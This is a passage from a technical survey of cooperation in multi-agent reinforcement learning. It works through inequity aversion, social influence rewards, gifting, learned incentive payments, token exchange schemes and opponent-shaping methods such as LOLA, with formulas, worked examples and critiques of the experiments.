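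The number a sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ sets how much it dislikes inequality. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted average, the same as the prosocial reward above. Lower values of ρ give more weight to the smaller payoff. With a = 0.5, payoffs of 4 and 1 are worth 2.5 at ρ = 1, about 2 as ρ approaches zero, 1.6 at ρ = −1 and close to 1 when ρ is very negative. Payoffs of 2.5 and 2.5 are always worth 2.5. Wei and colleagues write that an agent with ρ = 0 ignores inequality, but by their formula that happens at ρ = 1.

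They also replaced the record of past rewards with the returns that follow each action, so an agent's update reflects how its action affected both players afterwards.

In two-player Cleanup, the best settings they found were a = 0.3, which gives the partner's reward more than twice the weight of one's own, and ρ = 0.2. To make the game harder, they had the cleaning beam fail half the time, and they counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times an episode. Both agents became cleaners in nine of ten training runs with the combined preference, in two of ten with inequity aversion, and in none with selfish agents or agents trained on the group's average reward. When agents were trained on the average, one of them always did all the cleaning. Agents with the combined preference earned 0.31 a step, against 0.18 for agents trained on the average, 0.14 for inequity-averse agents and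 0.12 for selfish ones. The advantage was smaller with a reliable beam, where both agents became cleaners in six of ten runs with the combined preference and three of ten with inequity aversion.

Changing one parameter at a time separated the effects of altruism and fairness. In Cleanup, more altruism increased the total amount of cleaning, while a stronger preference for fairness divided the work and rewards more evenly without changing the total. Equality fell sharply when altruism was extreme, much as it did in McKee and colleagues' uniform populations. In Harvest, nearly all of the effect came from altruism. The fairness setting made no significant difference until ρ reached −10, and even then the agents partly depleted the apples.

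The comparison with inequity aversion is weaker than the totals suggest. Wei and colleagues report tuning the settings of their own formula but not the envy and guilt weights. They also used two players where Hughes and colleagues used five, and their comparison of methods in Harvest uses a single random seed. Their agents rarely punish anyone, which avoids losses from fines, but punishment is what made envy useful in Harvest.

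### A comparison on equal terms

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* contains the most careful recent comparison of these preferences. Besides testing agents that estimate each other's rewards, the researchers rebuilt Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agent, a prosocial agent and an SVO agent, and gave all three access to everyone's true rewards. They tuned each on three random seeds, then trained the chosen version from scratch on eight new ones. This isn't an exact replication, because the agents learn by PPO and see the whole map, an inequity-averse agent can have both envy and guilt, and Commons Harvest, their version of Harvest, has seven players. The SVO agent's reward is also a weighted sum of its own and others' outcomes, instead of including McKee and colleagues' penalty for missing a target angle.

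The table shows the group's total reward, with 95% confidence intervals, and the reward of its poorest member:

| Agents | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: poorest | Commons Harvest: total | Commons Harvest: poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 ± 198 | 5 | 211 ± 2 | 28 |
| Inequity-averse | 964 ± 107 | 96 | −1,935 ± 4,576 | −771 |
| Prosocial | 1,530 ± 289 | 0 | 657 ± 86 | 1 |
| SVO (weighted sum) | 1,405 ± 316 | 5 | 744 ± 128 | 3 |
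| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 ± 93 | 252 | 271 ± 66 | 0 |

Inequity aversion nearly quadrupled production in Cleanup, so the original result there holds up with a different learning algorithm. In Commons Harvest it pushed the group's total far below zero, which only fines can do, and the very wide interval shows that the losses varied greatly between runs. Hughes and colleagues also found heavy losses to fines in Harvest, but their envious groups still earned more than selfish ones.

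The running example shows how fining could escalate. After the fine, the former leader is at −46 and trails one player by 46 points and three by 47. If it is also envious, with a weight of 5, its penalty is about 234 points a step, which gives it a strong incentive to fine back. One envious agent among four ordinary ones, which was enough in the original experiment, can't set off this exchange.

Prosocial agents had the highest collective return in Cleanup, but the group split into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Collective return doesn't reflect this inequality, so the researchers also calculated Nash welfare, a geometric mean that falls towards zero when any agent earns nothing. Prosocial agents scored 70 and inequity-averse agents scored 178.

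The agents in the last row did best on that measure, with 270, and divided both apples and cleaning almost equally. They estimate others' rewards from their own experience, and judge each player by what it can expect to earn next as well as what it has already earned. Looking ahead addresses a flaw in the original method, in which a player who has just cleaned the river has a lower smoothed total than one who has just eaten, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner too. When the researchers gave agents true rewards and a strong guilt weight, the agents stopped eating, as expected from the earlier estimate of 1.4 points of guilt per apple. The tuning procedure therefore selected a weak guilt weight.

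The researchers suspect that the true rewards are the obstacle. But the agents in the last row of the table differ from the original method in both the estimated rewards and the look-ahead, and either could explain the improvement. The look-ahead also made inequity aversion fail when agents could see only a 15-by-15 window around themselves, as in the original experiments. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation.

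In their third game, Escape Room, each of five players can pull a lever and lose 1 point, and if at least three pull it together, anyone standing at the door escapes with 10. The group does best when two players escape, for 20 − 3 = 17 points. Agents with guilt and no envy reached this result in every run, but the same players pulled the lever in every episode, a stable and very unequal division of labour. With the guilt weight of 1 that the researchers selected, a player who escapes at the first attempt is 11 points ahead of three others and loses 33 / 4 = 8.25 to guilt. It still gains 1.75, so guilt reduces the reward for escaping but doesn't make the player swap places.

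### Evolving the preference

These results depend heavily on the weights, which Wang and colleagues tried to find by evolution. They replaced the Fehr–Schmidt formula with a neural network that takes all players' smoothed rewards and outputs an intrinsic reward. The network has two hidden units, each of which stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, so it can imitate the envy and guilt terms or evolve into something else. In a second version, the network takes each player's expected future reward instead, an early form of the look-ahead. Agents learn their policies by reinforcement learning within a lifetime, while the reward networks mutate and compete over many lifetimes.

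Evolving such a preference in the obvious way should fail. If each agent carries its own reward network and meets partners at random, an agent whose network makes it generous earns less than its rivals, and selection removes it. Wang and colleagues tried two ways round this:

- **Sorting partners.** The system ranks agents by how cooperative they have recently been and puts similar agents in the same game, so that generous agents mostly benefit each other. In Cleanup the ranking uses the time spent cleaning, and in Harvest it uses how far an agent's return falls below the group's average.
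- **Sharing the reward network.** All five players in a game use the same reward network but have different policies. Policies survive according to what their own player earned, and reward networks according to what the whole group earned.

Sorting agents by cooperativeness requires a reliable measure of it, which most games don't provide. Wang and colleagues prefer the shared design and report that it resolves these dilemmas without a hand-written preference. It also keeps a reward network from adapting too closely to one policy, because the network has to work with whichever policies it is paired with.

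The shared design doesn't fully answer Hughes and colleagues' question of how cooperation can arise among individuals with separate interests. Selecting reward networks by the group's total reward reintroduces a common interest above the level of the individual agent. Wang and colleagues compare this to competition between groups in nature, which may have a similar effect. The design is still useful to engineers, since it needs the group's total reward only during training.

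### When the players are not alike

Agents can tell who is cooperating by comparing rewards only if cooperators earn about the same. Demir and colleagues found that inequity aversion could encourage defection when some players had better prospects than others. In their version of Harvest, five agents earned 1.5 points for an apple and five earned 0.5, and a hit with the beam removed a player for 25 steps instead of fining it. With inequity aversion, the low earners were so far behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. With social value orientation (SVO), the low earners learned to target the high earners because removing them narrowed the gap, even though the high earners had done nothing wrong and simply received more points per apple.

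Their remedy is to measure each player against its own range:

ê = (e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

In a Prisoner's Dilemma where one prisoner serves five extra years whatever happens, mutual cooperation gives sentences of one year and six years, which Fehr–Schmidt agents would treat as a large inequality. If we rescale each prisoner's payoffs to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, both score 0.67 for mutual cooperation, and their scores differ only when one defects and the other cooperates.

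Demir and colleagues made two further changes. Each agent gets its own multiplier on the social penalty, so that a player whose actions affect others more can face a stricter standard. Agents also no longer see everyone's totals. They see only the totals of players in view, and rely on those players' older estimates for everyone else. The revised agents learned to cooperate faster in Coins with unequal rewards, and in Harvest the two types were no longer removed from the game at different rates. The revised methods also did better when players had equal rewards but unequal abilities, such as when some had a wider beam.

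These tests may not expose a weakness in the rescaling, which is based on the range a player has experienced so far, although its potential may be much greater. A player that has been kept away from the apples and has just eaten its first is at the top of its range, so it scores 1 and appears to be doing as well as anyone. The designer also has to set the multipliers by hand, although Demir and colleagues suggest that agents could learn them.

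*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* includes a milder version of the same problem, in which two of five agents in Cleanup value an apple at 2 points. Those two ate about as many apples as the others and so earned about twice as much, whichever social preference the group had. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, applied to true rewards, that outcome is unfair and the two should eat less or clean more. But an agent that values everyone's apples as it values its own would calculate roughly equal rewards. Before any of these methods can make agents fair, a designer has to decide whether fairness means equal apples, equal rewards, or equal success relative to what each player could have had.

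## What happens when agents are rewarded for influencing others, or can pay them?

Inequity-averse agents have to know or estimate how much everyone else earns. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) avoids this with an intrinsic reward based only on what agents do, which an agent earns when its action changes another agent's behaviour. Other researchers let agents act on each other's rewards directly, by giving gifts or paying for particular behaviour. Influence can do harm as well as good, and a payment doesn't secure cooperation if the recipient takes it and defects anyway.

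### How the social influence reward works

Call the agent that earns the reward the influencer. The calculation has five steps:

1. The influencer acts, and the co-player sees this action before choosing its own.
2. The influencer works out how likely the co-player now is to take each of its possible actions.
3. It repeats this for the other actions it could have taken, keeping everything else about the situation the same.
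4. It averages all these distributions, weighting each by how likely the influencer was to choose the action behind it. The average describes a co-player that takes no notice of the influencer.
5. It receives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution in step 2 and the average in step 4 as a reward.

In symbols, with k as the influencer and j as the co-player,

c = Σⱼ D_KL [ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

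The sum runs over all co-players. The influencer then learns from a weighted sum of the game's reward and c.

Suppose that a co-player at the river in Cleanup can either stay there or walk to the orchard. To invent some numbers, it walks to the orchard with probability 0.9 if the influencer moves, and with probability 0.1 if the influencer stands still. If the influencer moves half the time, the average is 0.5, and moving earns 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. Standing still earns the same. If the influencer moves 90% of the time, the average rises to 0.82 and the rewards change:

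| How often the influencer moves | Reward for moving | Reward for standing still | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.03 | 1.24 | 0.15 |

An action that the co-player already expects changes little, so it earns little. A co-player that ignored the influencer would make every entry zero.

The last column is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. Jaques and colleagues prove that the influence reward equals this quantity on average. So an agent trained on it learns to make its actions and other agents' actions depend on each other, which the researchers expected to produce coordination.

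Influence differs from reciprocity, though. The formula contains no one's reward, so harmful influence can earn as much as helpful influence. If the co-player left the orchard 90% of the time because the influencer was aiming a fining beam at it, the influencer would earn the same 0.37. The formula also ignores what the co-player did earlier, so it doesn't reward the influencer for returning kindness or injury. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence another uncooperatively, and that whether cooperation follows may depend on the game and on how much weight the designer gives to influence.

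In their simplest test, one agent is trapped in a box, and the other can either open it or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. An ordinary A3C agent never opened the box. An agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, since freeing the trapped agent changes that agent's behaviour more than any other available action. The test suited the method well because the most influential action also helped the trapped agent.

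### Three experiments in Cleanup and Harvest

In the main experiments, groups of five agents played Cleanup and Harvest. For each type of agent, Jaques and colleagues searched over many training settings and plotted the results of the best one, with five random seeds. They dropped Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because the group's total is misleadingly high with one fewer harvester.

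In their basic influence experiment, Jaques and colleagues made some agents influencers, which computed their influence reward by reading the other agents' policies directly. They compared these groups with ordinary A3C agents and with agents that could see everyone's actions but received no influence reward. Seeing others' actions helped somewhat, and adding the influence reward eventually raised the collective reward significantly further in both games. The best settings used one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest. Neither measured influence with the KL divergence, but the researchers found that the choice among related measures mattered little. In Cleanup, the best setting also paid a bonus to the agents being influenced.

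In one Cleanup episode, the single influencer had learned to use its movements as a signal. The other agents wandered while they waited for apples to grow, but the influencer stood still unless it was going after an apple. When it set off, an agent that could not see that part of the map could infer that an apple was there, and when it stayed away from the orchard, an agent cleaning the river could infer that nothing had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance that honeybees use to direct each other to food. The example fits the arithmetic above, since an agent that seldom moves has a large effect when it does. However, the researchers picked this single case from high-scoring runs.

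**Influence through messages.** In the second experiment, each agent also sent one symbol from a small set at every step, and all the others received it on the next step. A separate policy chose the symbols and earned the influence reward, while the policy that moved the agent was trained only on the game's reward. These agents learned faster than agents whose messages earned only the game's reward, and they had a higher collective reward for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the message policy none of the game's reward.

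Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages avoids the problem of uncooperative influence because a listener can ignore a message. They reason that, since its moves are trained only on the game's reward, the listener will change its plans only if the message helps it earn more. Consistent with this, listeners were selective, with an agent's influence above its own average in fewer than 10% of steps. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, the agents most influenced by messages also tended to earn the most, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

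They add that lying didn't benefit agents in their experiments because the agents met repeatedly and a liar would have lost its influence. This reason doesn't apply to one-off encounters. The argument also covers only the listener's interests. In Harvest, a message that led a listener to the last apples in a thin patch would help the listener and hurt everyone else.

**Influence from a learned model of others.** In the third experiment, agents could not read each other's policies. Each agent instead trained a network to predict the others' next actions from their current actions and its own view of the map. It then used this network to estimate how they would have responded if it had acted differently. Because predictions about distant agents are unreliable, an agent earned influence reward only for co-players it could see. This version also no longer divided agents into influencers and influenced,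 since each action affects what the others do one step later. These agents earned more than agents that trained the same prediction network without the influence reward.

The final collective rewards were:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse (scores reported by Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
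| Influence from a learned model | 392 | 588 |

Every influence score is above the A3C baseline, but only three of the six beat inequity aversion. The version with a learned model, which makes the fewest assumptions about what agents can know, did best in Cleanup and worst of the three influence versions in Harvest. The inequity-averse scores come from the earlier paper and were not rerun alongside the influence agents.

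The reward has done less well on other kinds of task. *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (Fayad and Ibrahim, 2021) tested it on a game in which two agents must push a heavy box together. It scored 87, against 147 for the paper's own method, and its results varied greatly between runs. But that game has no conflict of interest, so it tests coordination and exploration more than cooperation in a dilemma.

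### Gifts with no conditions

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) describes gifting as a bounded, targeted form of social influence. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it by adding one action to the usual set, a beam that shares 1 point equally among all the agents it reaches. They tried three rules for who bears the cost:

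- **Zero-sum:** the giver loses what it gives, so gifts don't change the group's total.
- **Fixed budget:** each agent starts the episode with 40 points that it can only give away. Giving costs it nothing, and gifts add to the group's total.
- **Replenishable budget:** the same, except that the budget starts at zero and grows by 1 for every two apples the agent collects.

They tested these rules in a version of Harvest with ten agents, who could also remove each other from the game for 25 steps with a tagging beam. Agents without gifting collapsed from roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500, stripping the map of apples and earning very little. They recovered by tagging each other more, which left fewer agents competing for the apples. Agents with either kind of budget collapsed in the same way. Agents under the zero-sum rule had only a slight dip and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes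 earlier than the others.

The improvement probably doesn't come from an exchange of favours, because a gift in this game doesn't depend on what the recipient has done. The beam gives a reward to everyone within range, and the agents can't tell each other apart, so a recipient can take the gift and then strip the nearest tree. The zero-sum givers began tagging each other much earlier than the other groups, and all four groups ended up with the same number of agents in play, so gifting seems to have helped the zero-sum givers reach the same solution sooner. It's unclear from the data why only gifts that reduced the giver's own reward had this effect.

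*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) keeps the zero-sum and fixed-budget gifting rules, but makes the gift a separate yes-or-no decision so that an agent doesn't have to give up a move to give something.

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) describes how, in games like the Stag Hunt, gifts during training can reduce the risk of cooperating when the partner doesn't. In the Stag Hunt used earlier, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish player should cooperate only if its partner does so more than half the time. If the partner gave the player half a point whenever the player cooperated alone, the threshold would fall to one third. The gift has to depend on the player's action, because a gift given either way adds the same amount to both options.

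Kong and colleagues' empathy-based agents choose each gift according to how much the co-player's action helped them, so a co-player that stops helping stops receiving gifts. The agents need no central controller to divide up the rewards.

### Learning what to pay for

Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to learning when to pay other agents. It credits an action with the rewards that follow in the same episode, but a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, which usually takes many episodes. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) therefore built an agent, LIO, that accounts for the recipient's learning. Foerster and colleagues' opponent shaping also accounts for the other agent's learning, but influences it through moves in the game instead of payments.

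Besides its policy, a LIO agent has an incentive function, a neural network that takes its own observation and everyone else's actions and outputs a payment to each other agent. Payments range from zero to a fixed maximum of 2 or 3 points, so the agent can reward but never fine. The agents learn in a cycle:

1. All the agents play an episode, and each receives the game's reward plus any payments.
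2. Each recipient updates its policy to earn more of this total.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. Each payer changes its incentive function in whatever direction would have raised its own game reward in the new episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first one.

In the last step, the payer multiplies how much a change in its payments would have altered the recipient's update by how much the resulting change in policy would have altered the payer's reward.

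Yang and colleagues show how this works in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for exploiting a cooperator and −3 for being exploited. Defecting gains a player exactly 1 point whatever the other does, so a recipient becomes more cooperative only if

payment for cooperating − payment for defecting > 1

A partner's cooperation is always worth 2 points to the payer, so every update raises the payment for cooperating and lowers the payment for defecting. A recipient that defects loses the payment, and two agents that pay each other this way end up cooperating.

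The payer is under no such pressure to cooperate itself. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent paid its partner to cooperate and then defected. The pair's rewards from the game totalled about −3, worse than the −2 for mutual cooperation. A payment just above 1 would be enough to keep the partner cooperating, but would leave it with just above −2, hardly better than under mutual defection.

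It's also unclear how much the payer gives up. The cost of payments enters only the objective of the incentive function and is not deducted from the reward that trains the payer's policy. The weight on this cost was zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.0001 in Cleanup, so most of the reward paid out in those games was not taken from the payer. Yang and colleagues explain that a heavier cost drives payments to zero before either side has learned what the payments do.

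In a two-player version of the Escape Room described earlier, where a single pull of the lever opens the door, LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9. In a three-player version where two had to pull the lever, they came close to 8. They learned to reward others for pulling the lever and to give almost nothing for other actions. Ordinary learners ended with negative totals. Those with an added "give reward" action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely over 20 runs.

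In a small version of Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other ate nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The researchers used scripted agents to test which actions the eater rewarded. For much of training, the eater gave more reward for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Late in training it also rewarded misses, perhaps because its real partner no longer missed and it had forgotten the difference. The two LIO agents earned more than inequity-averse agents and nearly as much as agents trained centrally on the joint reward.

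*D3C* (2020), which proposes a competing method, questions the Cleanup result. It reports that a standard actor-critic method also did well under Yang and colleagues' settings, in which apples grow back quickly and the direction agents face is fixed. It also objects that each LIO agent needs access to every other agent's policy, payments and return. Yang and colleagues did test a version that estimates the others' policies from their behaviour. It solved the Escape Room more slowly, and it still needs to know what the others observe and earn.

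Recipients in these experiments can't refuse a payment. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept some and reject others. They leave open how to stop an agent from using payments to exploit others, and connect this problem to research on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces rewards.

### Tokens and reported rewards

A designer can also fix the payments in advance. In mutual acknowledgment token exchange (MATE), which Thomy Phan and colleagues proposed in 2022, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x in two phases. According to *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), two cooperators each gain 2x, while a defector who exploits a cooperator loses x and the cooperator gains x. The defector pays the cooperator, but the bonus for mutual cooperation is new reward that neither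 player gives up. Cooperation becomes the better choice if x is larger than both P − S and (T − R)/3, which means larger than 1 with the payoffs above.

The token has to be the right size for the game. If a designer multiplies every payoff by 10, the dilemma is the same, but a token of 1.5 no longer outweighs the gain from defecting. Altmann and colleagues replace the fixed token with the difference between the players' own rewards. Their method, DRIVE, works like this:

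1. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward so far in the current round of training, minus the reward it was sent. The reply is negative if the neighbour has been earning less.
3. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it gave.

Suppose one player keeps exploiting the other. The exploiter reports 0, the victim's average is −3, and the reply is −3. The exploiter's reward falls to −3 and the victim's rises to 0, so the two payoffs change places. The table shows what a player earns under each scheme, with the original payoffs and with payoffs ten times larger:

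| Scheme | Both cooperate | Cooperates, other defects | Defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| Tokens of 1.5 | 2 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| DRIVE | −1 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| No exchange, ×10 | −10 | −30 | 0 | −20 |
| Tokens of 1.5, ×10 | −7 | −28.5 | −1.5 | −20 |
| DRIVE, ×10 | −10 | 0 | −30 | −20 |

Under DRIVE, cooperating is better at either scale, whatever the other player does. The players fully exchange payoffs only if the victim's average has already fallen to −3. If the two have been cooperating and the victim's average is still about −1, a single defection leaves the defector with about −1, the same as if it had cooperated, so DRIVE removes the gain from an isolated defection but hardly punishes it.

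Altmann and colleagues tested these methods over 20 runs each in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins with two and four players, and Harvest with twelve. With stable rewards, MATE and DRIVE cooperated most in Coins and Harvest. They then made rewards grow steadily, decay, jump in steps or fluctuate during training. MATE's cooperation fell in almost every case, sometimes below that of ordinary learners. LIO's cooperation held steady in four-player Coins but fell elsewhere. DRIVE was largely unaffected, apart from brief dips when the fluctuating rewards came close to zero.

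These tests and the accompanying proofs assume that the change affects every agent equally. Altmann and colleagues cite noisy sensors and worn hardware as motivation, but these could distort only one agent's rewards, which would make the reported differences misleading.

DRIVE also depends on honest reports. Altmann and colleagues argue that a defector who stops reporting may escape the penalty for a while but gains no stable advantage, because it gives up the benefits of the exchange. This argument is weaker with two players, since an exploiter that neither reports nor replies keeps its payoff of 0 while its victim is left with −3. Altmann and colleagues also concede that false replies could impose undeserved penalties and undermine cooperation. Something outside the exchange, such as a norm that the group enforces with sanctions, would have to make agents take part.

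### Incentives that no agent pays

In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) have the designer learn a single reward function for the whole group. They recorded 500 episodes of randomly moving agents in a small version of Harvest, removing some of the apples halfway through each one. They then ranked the episodes by resilience, comparing how the group fared with and without the disruption on four measures: apples eaten, apples remaining, inequality, and the time agents went without food. From this ranking they inferred a reward function that gives more resilient episodes a higher total reward. Finally, they trained new agents on this function plus the usual reward for eating.

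In several versions, agents trained on resilience alone were overcautious, preserving apples but eating few of them. With the two rewards combined, two agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of test episodes, far less often than agents trained in other ways, and also ate more apples overall. In a larger game, four agents trained on the combined reward ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for ordinary PPO agents. The combined reward did not produce significantly better resilience scores than QMIX in the small game or PPO in the larger one.

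The best reward function used six hand-picked features, such as the number of apples left and each agent's distance from the nearest one. Versions that learned directly from the raw state did worse, perhaps because 500 episodes were too few. The method also requires a full view of the game and knowledge of when each disruption begins.

Agents don't pay each other under this scheme, and the shared reward depends on the state of the orchard, regardless of who caused it. An agent that strips a tree lowers the shared reward for everyone, including itself, so it has a reason to hold back. But agents that did nothing wrong also lose reward, and a newcomer trained only to eat would not be affected by this loss. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested a case where one agent moved at random for 150 steps, but such an agent is a much milder threat than a selfish one.

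## Can reciprocity arise from self-interest alone?

Inequity aversion, influence rewards and payments all change the rewards that agents learn from. Other researchers leave the rewards unchanged and look for conditions in which an agent that maximises only its own score still learns to return good for good and harm for harm. Some change the learning rule so that an agent accounts for how its behaviour affects what its partner learns. Others change the mix of training partners or let agents choose whom they play with. Lerer and Peysakhovich showed that amTFT can teach a selfish learner to cooperate, but they wrote its punishment rule by hand, whereas the agents in this section have to learn reciprocity themselves.

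### Looking one learning step ahead

A naive learner improves its policy as though its partner's policy were fixed. Foerster and colleagues proposed Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in which an agent instead improves the reward it will get after its partner's next learning step. Choosing behaviour for its effect on what a partner learns is now called opponent shaping.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the total rewards the agents can expect, which depend on both policies. The LOLA update follows in four steps:

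1. A naive partner moves its policy in the direction that raises its own reward. Its next step is Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is its learning rate.
2. The LOLA agent therefore maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead of V₁(θ₁, θ₂).
3. If the partner's step is small, this is approximately V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.
4. The agent moves θ₁ in the direction that increases this sum. Foerster and colleagues hold ∂V₁/∂θ₂ constant while working out that direction.

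The result is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ [ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) ]

where δ is the agent's own learning rate. If we delete the part that begins with η, we get the naive learner's update. The added part multiplies two quantities. ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is how much the agent gains when its partner's policy shifts, and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ is how much a change in the agent's policy alters what the partner will learn.

### Why the extra term favours tit-for-tat

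In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used (−1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for a player who defects against a cooperator, and −3 for that cooperator), cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2.

To simplify, suppose that the partner cooperates with the same probability q in every round. The agent cooperates with probability a if the partner has just defected, and with probability a + ρ if the partner has just cooperated. The number ρ measures how strongly the agent reciprocates, and tit-for-tat has a = 0 and ρ = 1. If the partner cooperates once more than it would have, it loses 1 point and gets back 2ρ points on average a round later, for a net gain of

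2γρ − 1

A naive partner learns to cooperate more only if this is positive. Foerster and colleagues used γ = 0.96 in their experiments, so ρ must be above 0.52.

The agent could become more cooperative by raising either a or ρ, but the extra term rewards only one of these changes:

- Raising a means cooperating more often whatever the partner does. This costs the agent points and leaves 2γρ − 1 unchanged, so the extra term is zero.
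- Raising ρ also costs the agent points, because it repays its partner more often. But it increases the partner's gain from cooperating by 2γ per unit of ρ, and the partner's cooperation is worth 2 − γρ points to the agent. The extra term is η × (2 − γρ) × 2γ, which is always positive.

If ρ starts at 0 and the partner cooperates half the time, the naive part of the update for ρ is −0.48 and LOLA's extra term is 3.84η. A naive learner therefore becomes less reciprocal, while a LOLA agent becomes more reciprocal if η is above 0.125.

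### How LOLA agents performed

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents 50 times. When the agents could calculate the derivatives exactly, they averaged −1.06 a round, close to full cooperation, and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%. When they had to estimate the derivatives from sampled games, they averaged −1.17 and the probability fell to 66%.

The researchers also paired different kinds of learner. "Second-order LOLA" assumes that its partner is a LOLA agent instead of a naive one.

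| Pair | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

An agent earns more with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever of the two its partner uses. An agent facing LOLA gains nothing by thinking one level further ahead. These results are encouraging signs that LOLA is stable, but Foerster and colleagues tested only learners that adjust their policies by small steps. They left open whether a wider search could find a strategy that exploits LOLA.

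In Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when the agents could read their partner's policy directly. When they had to estimate the policy from the partner's behaviour, the figure fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from an agent that takes every coin.

Two LOLA agents cooperate without any special training partners or matching rule. Later research showed that their learning rule is only part of the reason.

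### From reciprocity to extortion

A LOLA agent reciprocates only as much as doing so raises its own reward. In the example above, the partner learns to cooperate as soon as ρ passes 0.52. Suppose the agent never cooperates after a defection, and cooperates 60% of the time after the partner cooperates. Over a long game, a partner that always cooperates then averages −1.8, slightly better than the −2 it would get by always defecting. The agent averages −0.6, better than the −1 it would get from mutual cooperation. Game theorists call it extortion when one player makes cooperation just worthwhile for the other and keeps most of the gain.

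The table shows a mild case of extortion, in which the LOLA agent earns 0.26 more than its naive partner. The naive partner still earns more than it would with another naive learner, so being extorted can be better than mutual defection.

LOLA also requires the partner's policy and learning rate, and it treats the partner as a naive learner even when the partner is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because each assumes it can shape the other without adapting in turn. As a result, LOLA can move two agents away from a stable outcome they have already reached. COLA makes the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent. Another successor, Stable Opponent Shaping, blends LOLA with a steadier update that has stronger convergence guarantees, as *LOQA* (2024) explains.

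### Advantage alignment

A simpler successor replaces LOLA's second derivative with quantities that standard learning methods already calculate. An action's advantage is its expected reward minus the average for that situation. In ordinary policy-gradient learning, an agent makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment, introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), uses this instead:

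A₁(t) + β × [ Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k) ] × A₂(t)

The sum covers the agent's own advantages at all earlier steps k, A₂(t) is the partner's advantage from the agent's present action, and β sets the weight of the added term. If the game has recently gone better than expected for the agent, the sum is positive and the agent learns to take actions that help its partner. If it has gone worse than expected, the agent learns to take actions that hurt its partner. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) presents this ease of interpretation as one of the method's strengths.

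Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocators also multiply a running balance by their effect on the partner, but they receive the product as an added reward. Advantage Alignment instead derives this term from the agent's own long-run return. The paper proves that LOLA and LOQA, a related method, implicitly do the same thing in different ways.

The formula has two drawbacks. The agent has to estimate its partner's advantage, which requires some knowledge of the partner's rewards. The sum also doesn't distinguish good luck from a partner's kindness, so a lucky agent will learn to be generous to a partner that did nothing for it.

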